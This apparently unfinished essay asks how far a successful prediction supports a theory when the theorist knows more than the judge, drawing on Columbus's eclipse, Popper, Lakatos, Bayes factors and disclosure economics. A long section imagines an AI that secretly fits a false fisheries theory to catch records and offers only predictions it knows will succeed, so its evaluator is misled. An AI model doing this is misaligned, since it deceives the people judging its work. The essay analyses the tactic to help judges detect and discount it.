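# Novel predictions when the theorist knows more than the judge

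## What makes a prediction novel, and to whom

In the philosophy of science, a novel prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody knew or expected until the theory led them to it. Scientists and philosophers often give a theory extra credit when such a prediction succeeds, because they think a false theory would probably have failed. But a result that surprises one person may not surprise another who knows more or different things. An old example is the lunar eclipse that Christopher Columbus announced in Jamaica in 1504.

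Columbus had beached his last two ships on the island in June 1503. The islanders fed the crew for about six months and then stopped, dissatisfied with what the Spaniards offered in trade. Columbus owned an almanac by the astronomer Abraham Zacuto, with tables for 1475 to 1506, and saw in it that a total lunar eclipse was due shortly. He asked to meet the local leader on the day of the eclipse, told him that God was angry at the treatment of the crew, and said that the moon would rise that evening "inflamed with wrath". The moon rose red, and by his son Ferdinand's account, the islanders came running to the ships with provisions. Columbus withdrew to his cabin, timed the eclipse with an hourglass, and came out shortly before the end of the total phase to announce that God would forgive them.

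In this report, the theorist is the person or AI system that proposes a theory and offers predictions for it, and the judge is the person who decides how far to believe the theory. A result is novel to either one if that one did not know it and would not have expected it without the theory. The eclipse was novel to the islanders but not to Columbus, who would have expected a red moon that evening whatever he believed about God.

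### Risk and progress

In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. In Vienna in 1919, he had noticed that admirers of Freud and Adler saw confirmation in every case they met. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life to save the child, Adler's theory explains both men equally well by their feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun in the sky appear to have moved slightly away from it, which photographs of a solar eclipse could test. Popper argued that if Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found the effect definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted.

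Popper calls a prediction risky if, "unenlightened by the theory in question, we should have expected an event" that the theory rules out. He does not say who "we" are, which made little difference in Einstein's case. The theory conflicted with results that "everybody before Einstein would have expected". (Popper concedes in a footnote that this is slightly too simple, because classical physics yields about half of the shift in star positions on one assumption about light.) Einstein had no private table of star positions, so without relativity he would have expected much the same as his colleagues. But who "we" are matters a great deal for Columbus's eclipse prediction in Jamaica, which was very risky if "we" are the islanders and not risky at all if "we" are Columbus or anyone else with a copy of Zacuto's tables.

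Columbus's prediction also escapes Popper's best-known complaint about soothsayers, that they predict things so vaguely that they can hardly fail. Columbus named the evening and described what the moon would look like, so everyone present could have seen him fail. Popper also held that confirming evidence should count only if it results from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". That condition comes closer to identifying the fault, since Columbus made no such attempt. But the islanders could have worked that out only if they had known about the almanac.

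Imre Lakatos's radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) moved the question from single theories to research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members do not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to deal with contrary observations. It is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts, some of which observation then confirms. It is degenerating if its members devise theories only to accommodate facts they already know. In Newton's day, Lakatos recounts, the popular theory treated a comet as "a signal from an angry God". Edmond Halley, working from Newton's theory and a short stretch of one comet's path, calculated that it would return in seventy-two years, and it came back after both men were dead. Lakatos insisted that a theory's scientific value is independent of anybody's mind. Yet the novel facts in the talk are ones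 that were "undreamt of" or that contradicted earlier or rival programmes, and whether a fact is undreamt of depends on which people one considers. To the islanders, Columbus's account of divine anger would have looked progressive, because it predicted an eclipse that none of them had foreseen. Like Columbus, Halley foresaw what he predicted, but he did so only by using the theory that the comet's return later supported.

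### Four kinds of novelty

Lakatos made so much depend on novel facts that philosophers spent much of the following decade arguing over which facts are novel (Douglas and Magnus 2013, *State of the field*). The debate produced several definitions, which differ in whose knowledge they refer to.

The oldest definition, the temporal one, counts a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, gives the example of Augustin Fresnel, who in 1819 entered a wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Arago tested this and found the spot. The relevant knowledge is everybody's, or what is "known to science", a phrase of the philosopher Alan Musgrave's that Worrall (2006) quotes in *Theory-Confirmation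 and History*. Whether Columbus's eclipse was novel in this sense depends on whether a fact must be observed to be known, since astronomers had calculated the eclipse but it had not yet happened. Few philosophers still defend the temporal definition, mainly because of the planet Mercury. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit slowly shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. General relativity gave the right figure, and most people think this success supports the theory even though the fact was old.

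In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed judging novelty by how the theorist built the theory, regardless of when the evidence became known. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory it supports. John Worrall defended a version of this view in 1978 with the slogan that one cannot "use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. Zahar held that Einstein did not rely on Mercury's orbit to build general relativity, which would make the orbit use-novel, but Douglas and Magnus list this among the cases that historians still dispute. On this view, novelty depends only on which of the theorist's knowledge went into the theory. The eclipse is not use-novel for Columbus's story of God's anger, because he took the evening and the darkened moon from the almanac and fitted the story around them.

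Musgrave objected that two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes would then have different amounts of evidence for it. The route is also hard to recover. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* uses Lavoisier's oxygen theory as an example. Some historians trace the theory to the release of air from heated metal compounds, others to the weight that metals gain when they burn, and each account gives a different list of facts that support the theory. Contemporaries have nearly as much trouble as historians. Douglas and Magnus observe that it is fairly easy to find out whether a prediction came before the evidence, but harder to find out whether the theorist used that evidence.

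In 1982 Michael Gardner proposed a simpler criterion, that a fact is novel if the person who constructed the theory did not know it at the time. Suppose that a chemist derives the melting point of a compound from a new theory, unaware that a foreign journal printed the figure a year ago. The figure is novel by Gardner's criterion, though not in the temporal sense, because only the theorist's knowledge counts. The eclipse is not novel by his criterion, provided that reading a reliable table is a way of knowing. This proviso matters because a theorist may be ninety per cent sure of a result without knowing it, and predicting such a result also carries little risk. Novelty to the theorist, as defined above, therefore requires that the theorist did not expect the result on other grounds.

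Carrier objects to Gardner that the judge has to take theorists' word about what they knew. Gardner had replied that professional ethics forbid scientists to feign ignorance, just as they forbid inventing data. Carrier finds the comparison misleading because other people can check data by repeating the experiment, but have no comparable way to check what a scientist knew. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up. They think such deceptions are rare, but that judgement is about scientists working among peers who know roughly as much as they do.

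Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a theory should be compared with its best rival. A fact is novel for the theory if the rival does not also entail it. On this definition, Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because Newtonian physics gets it wrong, but the precession of the equinoxes does not, because it follows from both theories. Worrall finds this extraordinary, since it implies that Newton's theory lost the support of the equinoxes when Einstein's theory appeared, although nothing in Newton's theory or in the sky had changed. He concludes that the equinoxes support both theories and favour neither when the two are compared. That seems right, but Musgrave's definition is still useful to someone who has to choose between explanations, as the islanders did. It makes novelty depend on which theories a community has thought of. The eclipse was novel for the islanders, who had no rival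 theory that supplied the date, but not for European astronomers, who could predict it without any appeal to God. A judge can compare a theory only with the rivals the judge has heard of, and the theorist may know a better one.

### Mill's "ignorant vulgar"

Philosophers have long disputed predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theorist predicted it than when the theorist built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to a nineteenth-century exchange between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that luck cannot explain how a theory gets a surprising prediction right, so such a theory must be true. Mill answered in 1843 that fulfilled predictions are well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight.

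Mill's phrase is rude, but he is right that how impressive a fulfilled prediction seems depends on what the audience does not know, whether or not predictivism is true. In the same book, he says country people trusted the weather prophecies of almanac-makers because they noticed the few successes each season and overlooked the many failures. They did not know the record of failures, whereas the audience in Jamaica did not know the source of the success. Educated people can be ignorant in either way. A professor appraising a theory from someone with far more information about the subject is, when making that judgment, in the same position as the people Mill called vulgar.

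Barnes gives a more modern example of a judge in the same position, an heir with no financial expertise who must choose between two advisers. Both can explain the price movements of the past five years, but one gave the explanation before the five years began and the other afterwards. Most people would prefer the adviser who predicted the movements. This is reasonable if the adviser had no other way of knowing where prices would go, but the heir would struggle to tell whether that was so. Even without inside information, the adviser may have succeeded because of a general knowledge of markets, in which case the success gives little support to the particular strategy on offer.

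### The Bayes factor

A judge's surprise is an unreliable guide to risk. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2014) argues that feeling surprised by a result is not enough. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they would be unlikely to fit it so well if it were false. Mayo adds that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. After someone dented Mayo's parked Camaro, a search near the scene turned up a car whose tail fin matched the dent and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had built the hypothesis about the culprit to fit the dent, but it was still well supported because the wrong car would have been unlikely to match so well.

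Mayo works with the error rates of tests. A simpler way to put a number on the same idea is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false:

Bayes factor = P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

A person updates a belief by multiplying the odds on the theory by the Bayes factor. If an islander at first gives Columbus's theory a probability of 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99. If the theory is true, the moon is certain to turn red. If it is false, the islander puts the chance of an eclipse on any given evening at 1 in 1,000 (an illustrative figure). The Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent. Columbus can also start at 1 per cent, but for him a red moon is practically certain whether or not God is angry, so the Bayes factor is 1 and his belief does not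 change.

The islander's arithmetic is correct, but 0.001 is the wrong figure to use. It is the chance of an eclipse on a random evening, and Columbus did not pick the evening at random. A theorist can build a false theory around results the judge has not seen, or offer only predictions that are likely to come true for reasons unrelated to the theory. In both cases, the judge will set the denominator too low.

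Worrall notes that Bayesians define every probability relative to a particular person's background knowledge, and objects that this makes the approach unacceptably subjective. In practice, he says, they tacitly assume that everyone has the same background knowledge. That assumption is false when the theorist knows more than the judge, and the subjectivity then becomes useful because anyone who states a Bayes factor has to settle whose knowledge it rests on. Columbus's factor of 1 is also related to the problem of old evidence, which is that someone already certain of a fact cannot become more confident in a theory by learning it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed calculating as if the person did not know the fact but knew everything else. This would not change Columbus's factor, because he would still have the almanac. To change it, we would also have to remove his grounds for expecting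 the eclipse, and Worrall already thinks it extremely tricky to make sense of removing the fact alone.

### AI systems as theorists

AI systems now propose theories too. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys machines that form hypotheses, deduce their consequences and test them by experiment, starting with Adam, a robot that did this in yeast genetics. King lists "nature is honest" among the advantages of science as a field for AI, meaning that the physical world does not set out to deceive the experimenter, as people in business or politics may. Someone who only hears about the theory and its successes lacks this advantage, because they depend on the theorist's account rather than on the experiment itself.

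Experts already appraise AI-written theories, and rate them highly. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of female authors, are associated with its discussing racial or gender inequality, and to give a theory that explained the pattern. Two senior academics rated a random subset of the theories without knowing who or what had written them, and a language model rated the full set. Both the academics and the model preferred the AI theories to those of the doctoral scholars and the senior researchers. The AI systems also predicted better on two of the four prediction tasks. The gap was largest in predicting how pairs of features combine in papers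 on racial inequality, where the AI systems averaged 0.400 and the humans 0.128, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the corresponding task for gender inequality, both groups were near chance. The AI theories were more elaborate, typically with about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, compared with five paths and two unobserved variables in the human theories. Among the AI theories, those with more paths received higher ratings from the language model but did not predict the data any better. Li and colleagues could establish this because they had set the questions and withheld the results until every theorist had made a prediction.

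## How a better-informed theorist makes a false theory look successful

Judges often have less control than Li and colleagues had, because the theorist also suggests what to check. If the theorist knows more than the judge, a false theory can pass every check. The theorist may have built the theory around results the judge has not seen (hidden accommodation). Or it may leave the theory unchanged and offer only the consequences it expects to hold for reasons independent of the theory (selective offering).

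An invented example illustrates both. An AI system proposes the false theory that sardine catches collapse a fixed number of years after a peak in sunspot activity. The judge is an ecologist who knows the subject in general but, unlike the AI, has never read the old catch records of individual ports.

### Hidden accommodation

The AI knows from the records that catches collapsed at three ports in three particular years. Its theory has several adjustable parts, such as the length of the delay, how high a sunspot peak must be to count, and an allowance for water temperature. The AI tries different settings until the theory implies all three collapses. Then it presents the finished theory to the ecologist and says that, if the theory is right, catches should have collapsed at these ports in these years. The ecologist, who would have given each collapse a 1 in 10 chance, looks up the records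 and finds all three. The ecologist reasons that a false theory would pass that test one time in a thousand.

In fact it would pass nearly every time. Suppose the adjustable parts allow 5,000 settings, and each setting independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three results. The chance that at least one matches is then over 99 per cent. The AI was almost certain to find a version that fitted, whether or not sunspots affect sardines.

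Everything the AI told the ecologist was true except the theory itself, which the AI may believe. The theory does imply the collapses, and they did happen. But the ecologist wrongly assumed that the AI settled the theory's details without having the results. The AI would need to lie only if the ecologist asked whether it had them and it wanted to preserve that assumption.

The physicist Steven Weinberg thinks people stress prediction because commentators on science have traditionally not trusted the theorist, who may adjust a theory to fit the facts already known. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, quotes this remark and gives an example of an adjustment that was easy to spot. Within a day of the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Their claims carried little weight because all nineteen had called after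 the first news reports. But a listener who had missed the news could easily have mistaken a caller's knowledge of the explosion for inside knowledge.

Fitting a theory to known results is not a fault in itself, as Mayo's example of the dented Camaro showed. The wrong car would probably not have matched the dent, but the AI's search would have found a version of the sunspot theory that fit the results even if the theory were false.

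Worrall's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that data used to fix an adjustable part of a theory support the finished version only if there is separate evidence for the theory's core. When sodium light passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength from the fringes, but the calculation does not show that light is a wave. In the same way, if sunspots do affect sardines, the three collapses might show how long the delay is. The ecologist wrongly takes them as evidence that sunspots affect sardines, because they seem to follow from a theory that was already complete.

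### Selective offering

Now suppose that the AI fixed every detail of its theory before it read any catch records. The theory implies a collapse in a particular year at each of 40 ports. The AI then reads the records, finds that a few of these collapses happened, and mentions three of them to the ecologist as consequences worth checking. The ecologist sees three specific claims, all correct. The AI doesn't mention the other 37 collapses, and the ecologist may not realise that the theory implies them.

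A check for use-novelty would not catch this, because the AI did not use the records to build the theory, and dated drafts could prove that. The AI has again said nothing false, provided it does not claim that these three consequences are the theory's only ones or a fair sample of them.

The theorist need not intend to deceive anyone. Most theorists check the consequences of an idea against what they already know and leave out any that look wrong. This can seem like ordinary care, since an implausible consequence may come from a mistake in the derivation. A theorist asked for three good tests will also tend to think first of results that already seem likely. Training that rewards correct answers would encourage the same habit in an AI system, even if the system doesn't know which results the judge is unaware of. Such a theorist could sincerely say it was offering its best predictions.

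Selection can occur even when no theorist does the selecting. In *Reply to Hudson*, Colin Howson (2007) imagines enough computers, each printing a different sequence of ones and zeros, that one is certain to match 99 tosses of a coin. None of them uses a reliable method for predicting the tosses, but someone who saw only the successful computer would be very impressed. A judge who hears only from theorists whose predictions came true is in much the same position.

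### Three successes out of forty

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that if the sunspot theory is false, each of the 40 collapses had a 10 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. If the theory is true, all 40 happened. The AI knows which collapses happened and offers exactly three of them whenever at least three did. The ecologist initially gives the theory a probability of 1 per cent.

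An ecologist who ignores the selection calculates that three such successes have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 if the theory is false. The Bayes factor is 1,000, so belief rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, as it did for the islander who watched Columbus's eclipse.

But what the ecologist has learned is that the AI could find three successes among 40 consequences. Even if the theory is false, about four of the 40 will come true by chance. To get the probability of at least three, subtract the probabilities of none, exactly one and exactly two from 1:

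1 − 0.9⁴⁰ − 40(0.1)(0.9³⁹) − 780(0.01)(0.9³⁸) ≈ 1 − 0.015 − 0.066 − 0.142 ≈ 0.78

Assuming the AI was equally likely to offer any of the successes it could have offered, the correct Bayes factor is therefore 1 divided by 0.78, or about 1.3, and belief should rise only to about 1.3 per cent. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, reproduces a scale based on the work of Harold Jeffreys, on which a Bayes factor above 100 is "extreme evidence" and one between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal", so the ecologist has treated anecdotal evidence as extreme.

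The size of the error depends on how many consequences the theorist could choose from:

| Consequences to choose from | Chance of at least three successes if the theory is false | Correct Bayes factor | Belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 14 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

When the theory has only three consequences, the ecologist's figure of 1,000 is right, even though the AI knew all three results beforehand. Knowing the results doesn't make the figure wrong if the theorist could not choose which to offer and did not choose the theory to fit them. In practice the judge seldom knows which row of the table applies, because a theory of any breadth has more consequences than anyone has listed. The calculation also assumes that the AI would have presented only three successes however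 many it had. If it would have presented more when it had them, stopping at three counts against the theory. Economists' models of strategic disclosure allow for this possibility.

### When the theorist is only partly informed

Most theorists do not know for certain which of their predictions will succeed. Suppose the AI has not seen the catch records but has read about currents, wars and overfishing, and so expects collapses at some of the ports for reasons unrelated to sunspots. Its theory-free forecast for a result is the probability it would give that result without relying on the sunspot theory. The AI offers three consequences of the theory, each with a theory-free forecast of 0.95. The ecologist, who knows less, would have given each 0.1.

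A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.95 happen about 95 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If the AI is calibrated and the sunspot theory is false, all three predictions will succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857. The Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.857, or about 1.17, so belief in the theory should rise from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

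The denominator is therefore the theorist's theory-free forecast, not the judge's. An ecologist would give up 0.1 on learning that a calibrated, better-informed forecaster had given the prediction a probability of 0.95. Having to estimate that forecast is harder, but 0.1 is still the wrong number for a prediction that the AI picked because it looked safe.

This rule depends on an assumption about the offer itself. Let T be the theory, O the fact that the AI held these forecasts and offered these three predictions, and E the fact that all three succeeded. The ecologist has learned both O and E, and the Bayes factor for the two together is a product:

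P(E and O | T) / P(E and O | not T) = [P(E | O and T) / P(E | O and not T)] × [P(O | T) / P(O | not T)]

The ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 divided by the theorist's forecast, or 1.17 here. The ratio in the second pair measures what the ecologist learns about the theory from the offer alone. The rule assumes that this ratio is 1, which means that the ecologist learns nothing from the offer because the AI was equally likely to have predictions like these to offer whether the theory was true or false.

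That rule is seldom exactly right. The fully informed AI was certain of the three collapses, so its forecast for each was 1 and the first ratio was also 1. The whole factor of 1.3 came from the second ratio, because the AI always has three successes to offer if the theory is true, but only 78 per cent of the time if it is false. With 100 consequences to choose from, the second ratio is almost exactly 1, and with only three it is 1,000. The rule is a good approximation when the theorist had plenty to choose from, and a bad one when it had little or no choice. The second ratio can also fall below 1. If the AI would have offered bolder predictions had it found better support for its theory, then its choice of safe ones counts against the theory.

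Four other assumptions affect the figure of 1.17:

- The theory makes each result certain. If it makes each only 98 per cent probable, the factor falls to about 1.10.
- The three successes are independent if the theory is false. Otherwise the denominator should be the AI's forecast that all three will happen, which could lie anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95.
- The AI is calibrated on the predictions it offers, when the theory is false. An AI that is calibrated on average may still tend to pick the results about which it is overconfident, and those predictions are riskier than its forecasts suggest.
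- The forecast really is theory-free. An AI that already gives the theory a probability of one half, and would give a result 0.90 if the theory were false, will report an overall probability of 0.95. The figure to use is 0.90.

The last of these matters most for a judge trying to find out what the AI expected, because an AI asked how likely a result is will normally give the overall probability.

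### Severity and the choice of tests

Mayo reaches a similar verdict without assigning probabilities to theories. A severe test is one that a theory would probably fail if it were false, and Mayo applies this standard to the whole method of testing. When someone selects or constructs a hypothesis to fit the data, Mayo asks how likely the rule they followed was to produce so good a fit with a false hypothesis.

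When the theorist chooses the predictions, that choice is part of the method. If the ecologist draws three of the 40 ports at random, a false theory has a 0.999 probability of failing the test. If the fully informed AI chooses the ports, a false theory fails only if fewer than three collapses happened, which has a probability of 0.22. If the partly informed AI chooses three ports to which it gives a 0.95 probability of collapse, the probability of failure is about 0.14. Only the random draw is a severe test, even if the ecologist checks the same three ports and finds the same results in all three cases.

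Mayo's example is a clinical trial in which the treatment shows no benefit overall. The researcher then searches the data by age, sex, education and so on, and tries different measures of benefit, until some group of treated patients appears to have done better. Mayo asks how likely such a search is to find an impressive result in some group even if the treatment does nothing. Someone who tries just 20 unrelated factors will find at least one "statistically significant" correlation more than half the time.

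The researcher in the trial searches for a hypothesis that fits the data, as in accommodation, whereas a selective theorist keeps the hypothesis and searches for data that fit it. Mayo's term "biasing selection effects" covers both. It also covers selection that makes severity impossible to assess, as when the AI does not tell the ecologist how many consequences it passed over.

Mayo uses such cases to criticise Bayes factors. Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who defend Bayes factors, accept that the severity of a test does not affect them. Mayo concludes that a Bayes factor can indicate strong evidence for a claim when nobody has done much to look for the claim's flaws. That is a fair criticism of the ecologist's Bayes factor of 1,000. But 1.3 is also a Bayes factor, and it is lower because the data now include how the AI came to offer those three results. Mayo also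 rejects compensating for selection by giving the hypothesis a lower starting probability, because the fault lies in the test. The calculation for the 40 ports does not do this. It keeps the starting probability at 1 per cent and changes only the denominator.

Mayo and many Bayesians do disagree about optional stopping, in which researchers go on collecting data until the result suits them. Many Bayesians hold that if the researchers report every observation, their reason for stopping adds nothing to the evidence. Mayo answers that the practice still raises the chance of a misleading result. A judge faced with selective offering does not have to settle that disagreement, because the theorist has not reported the results from 37 ports.

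### The objection from Keynes and Howson

John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, would have objected to the attention paid here to what the theorist knew. "The peculiar virtue of prediction," he wrote, "is altogether imaginary." He held that support for a hypothesis depends on how many instances people have examined and how those instances resemble one another, not on whether the hypothesis was proposed before or after they were examined. For example, if Bode's law, a numerical rule for the planets' distances from the sun, holds for seven planets, it is equally probable whether it was proposed before or after astronomers examined the seventh. Keynes thought that people trust advance predictions because anyone who proposes a hypothesis early usually has some other reason for it. That reason adds support, but a lucky guess is no better supported for having been made in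 advance.

Howson and the physicist Allan Franklin (1991), in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, took a similar view of Dmitri Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict elements later discovered by chemists. Hudson's *Howson on Novel Prediction* (2006) recounts their thought experiment. Suppose Mendeleev had worked out the table privately, and published it only after other people had found the elements without it, showing that they fitted. If he later revealed that he had had the table all along, Howson and Franklin say, this "autobiographical revelation" should not change the strength of the evidence. Hudson disagrees, arguing that successful predictions can show that the predictor has reliable advance knowledge. But many philosophers share Howson and Franklin's underlying worry. Jarrett Leplin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, doubts that a theorist's hopes,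 knowledge or intentions could have much to do with how well supported the theory is.

Keynes and Howson may well be right about how far a given body of evidence supports a theory, but the judge also has to work out what the evidence is. Keynes endorses the mathematician James Bernoulli's maxim that we must take into account all the information we have. He says that a stranger might use Post Office statistics to estimate the probability that Keynes will post a letter without a stamp, but that those figures would have very little bearing on the question for Keynes himself. The ecologist knows that catches collapsed at three ports and that an AI with access to the records picked those ports. The ecologist would break Bernoulli's maxim by using the first fact and ignoring the second.

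If the ecologist had drawn three ports at random and found a collapse at each, that would be strong evidence that the theory holds at the other 37 too. But if the AI chose the three because it knew they were successes, the judge learns almost nothing from them about the rest. Mendeleev's case is different because the chemists could see the whole table and compare it with all the known elements, so his private history had no influence on which facts reached them.

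Some people think it safer to approach statistics without a theory in mind, because a researcher who has one will be tempted to "cook" the evidence. Keynes finds no logical basis for this view, and concedes only that it need be considered "when the impartiality of an investigator is in doubt". This exception is too narrow, because an impartial theorist who offers the predictions they think most likely to succeed will mislead the judge just as much.

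The objection is much stronger if the theorist shares everything it knows. Suppose the AI gives the ecologist the records for all 40 ports, along with its forecasts and the reasons for them. If catches collapsed at only four ports, the other 36 refute the theory. If they collapsed at all 40, the evidence for it is overwhelming, no matter who first drew attention to which port. The ecologist can also detect hidden accommodation by seeing how many settings the AI tried and what other theories would fit as well. The judge then has the same evidence as the theorist, and Keynes is right that prediction adds nothing, or almost nothing.

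The philosopher Roger White argues that a little would remain (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes his view). Even someone with all the scientific community's evidence cannot be sure how reliably scientists weigh evidence, and successful predictions are a sign that they weigh it reliably. A theorist may also be unable to share everything. An experienced fisherman may expect a bad year without being able to say why, and an AI whose forecast draws on millions of documents may be no better able to list its reasons.

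## How judges should discount selected predictions, and how far people do

A judge who is certain that a prediction will succeed should not change their mind when it does. Let T be the theory and E the success of the prediction. The judge's present belief in T must equal the average of the two beliefs they might hold after the test, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E)

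Belief after a success therefore cannot exceed P(T) divided by P(E). Suppose the ecologist from the sardine example gives a theory a probability of 10 per cent. If they think a prediction has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a success could make them certain of the theory. If they think it has a 95 per cent chance, a success can raise their belief to at most 10.5 per cent.

An ecologist who knows that the AI offers only predictions it is sure of can apply this discount before hearing the prediction, just as someone who knows nothing about horses can expect a friend who bets only on fixed races to win. The same equation makes failure more damaging. If a success that the ecologist thought 95 per cent likely would have raised belief only to 10.5 per cent, a failure must reduce it to zero.

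Once a prediction's success is no longer informative, the judge can still learn from what the theorist chose to offer and what the theorist left out.

### What silence tells the judge

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out what buyers should infer when a seller says nothing about the quality of the goods. Their argument also applies to theories. Suppose a laboratory has tested the sunspot theory and graded it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely beforehand. The laboratory sends its report only to the AI, which can show it to the ecologist or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The ecologist knows all this, and the AI wants the ecologist to think as well of the theory as possible.

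If the AI kept quiet whatever the grade, an ecologist who heard nothing would expect the average grade, 3. An AI holding a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show the report. That leaves grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so an AI holding a 3 should show it too. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so an AI holding a 2 should also show it. An ecologist who hears nothing should therefore assume the grade is 1.

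If the ecologist had known that the sunspot theory implied 40 collapses and that the AI had the records for every port, this reasoning would have revealed the selection. Because the AI reported only three successes and would have mentioned a fourth, the ecologist could have inferred that the theory's predictions failed at the other 37 ports.

The argument fails if the judge cannot tell what the theorist knows. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers whose investors are unsure whether the managers have any news to report. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Suppose there is an even chance that the laboratory never finished its report, and that an AI without a report cannot prove it has none. Because a silent AI may have no report, the ecologist should take silence to mean a grade of about 2.6 on average. That is better than a 1 or a 2, so an AI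 with either grade stays quiet. The theorist can hide less as the judge becomes surer of what the theorist knows. If the ecologist is 90 per cent sure that the AI has the report, she should take silence to mean about 1.7, and the AI can hide only a 1.

Dye's investors know what sort of news a manager might have, whereas the ecologist may not know that the theory implies anything about the other ports. Limited space also gives a theorist an innocent reason to leave out predictions, as when someone asks an AI for only three.

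Even when the judge knows what the theorist knows, the argument works only if the judge follows it through. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game very like the one about grades. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or withheld it. The second player then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. The first players tended to show high numbers and withhold low ones. Many second players were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld and guessed too high, unless they received feedback after each round.

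### Knowing where to look

So far the theorist's private knowledge has been about how a test will come out. A theorist may instead know which test is worth running, and that can help the judge. Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, give the example of a prosecutor who has evidence that a defendant holds a secret offshore account, in either country A or country B. The money in it is either legal or the proceeds of corruption. The four combinations of country and source are equally likely, and the judge will convict only if certain of guilt. The prosecutor can order a full investigation of the banks in one country, but this will reveal nothing about money held in the other.

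A prosecutor who has to guess the country picks the right one half the time, and half of those defendants are guilty, so the chance of a conviction is 25 per cent. If a private source reveals which country holds the account, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The prosecutor's private knowledge doubles the convictions without misleading the judge, because everyone convicted is still guilty. The additional convictions are of guilty defendants who would have escaped because the prosecutor searched the wrong country.

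Even a prosecutor who also knew whether the money was legal could not exploit a judge this strict, because no choice of country would produce proof of guilt against an innocent defendant. The ecologist has no such protection, because catches can collapse even if the sunspot theory is false.

Alonso and Câmara also prove that, under one condition, private knowledge never helps a persuader, whatever the two parties want. A persuader with private knowledge can follow a rule that chooses a test based on that knowledge. The condition is that, for every such rule, some single available test reveals at least as much as the private knowledge and the chosen test together. A persuader without the knowledge could then run that single test, report its results in as much or as little detail as needed, and convey anything a persuader who had it could convey. The condition always holds if one of the available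 tests reveals the whole truth. For example, if a single investigation could cover both countries, a prosecutor with no private source would also win a conviction half the time.

In such cases expertise can even harm the persuader. Alonso and Câmara apply their result to a retailer deciding whether to train its sales staff. If the retailer can offer customers only a few limited ways of trying a product, an expert salesperson helps by choosing the best one for each customer. But if it has a test from which customers could learn everything, the expert hurts the retailer, which would have preferred to keep some of the results vague. An expert who knows that the product suits a customer has a reason to prove it, so customers can take vagueness as a bad sign, much as the ecologist should take silence to mean a low grade. Customers therefore learn more than the retailer wants them to.

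A complete set of catch records comes close to a test that reveals the whole truth about the sunspot theory. If the AI could offer that test, its private knowledge should give it no advantage, on average, over an ecologist who reasons correctly and knows that the test was available. The result does not guarantee that the AI would offer the test.

It also assumes that tests cost the persuader nothing. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, drops that assumption and finds that what the judge learns depends on whether good or bad news is more expensive to produce. In a drug trial, bad news may cost more, because the company has to treat the patients who do not recover. Companies with better private evidence then run more informative trials than they otherwise would, to set themselves apart from those with worse evidence, and the regulator can infer what a company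 knows from the trial it chooses. If good news costs much more, as when a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for every feature that works, confident and doubtful entrepreneurs may choose the same test, which can be less informative than the one an entrepreneur with no private knowledge would choose. A theorist's willingness to run a demanding test is therefore a sign of confidence only if confidence makes the test more attractive to run.

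### The two-site model

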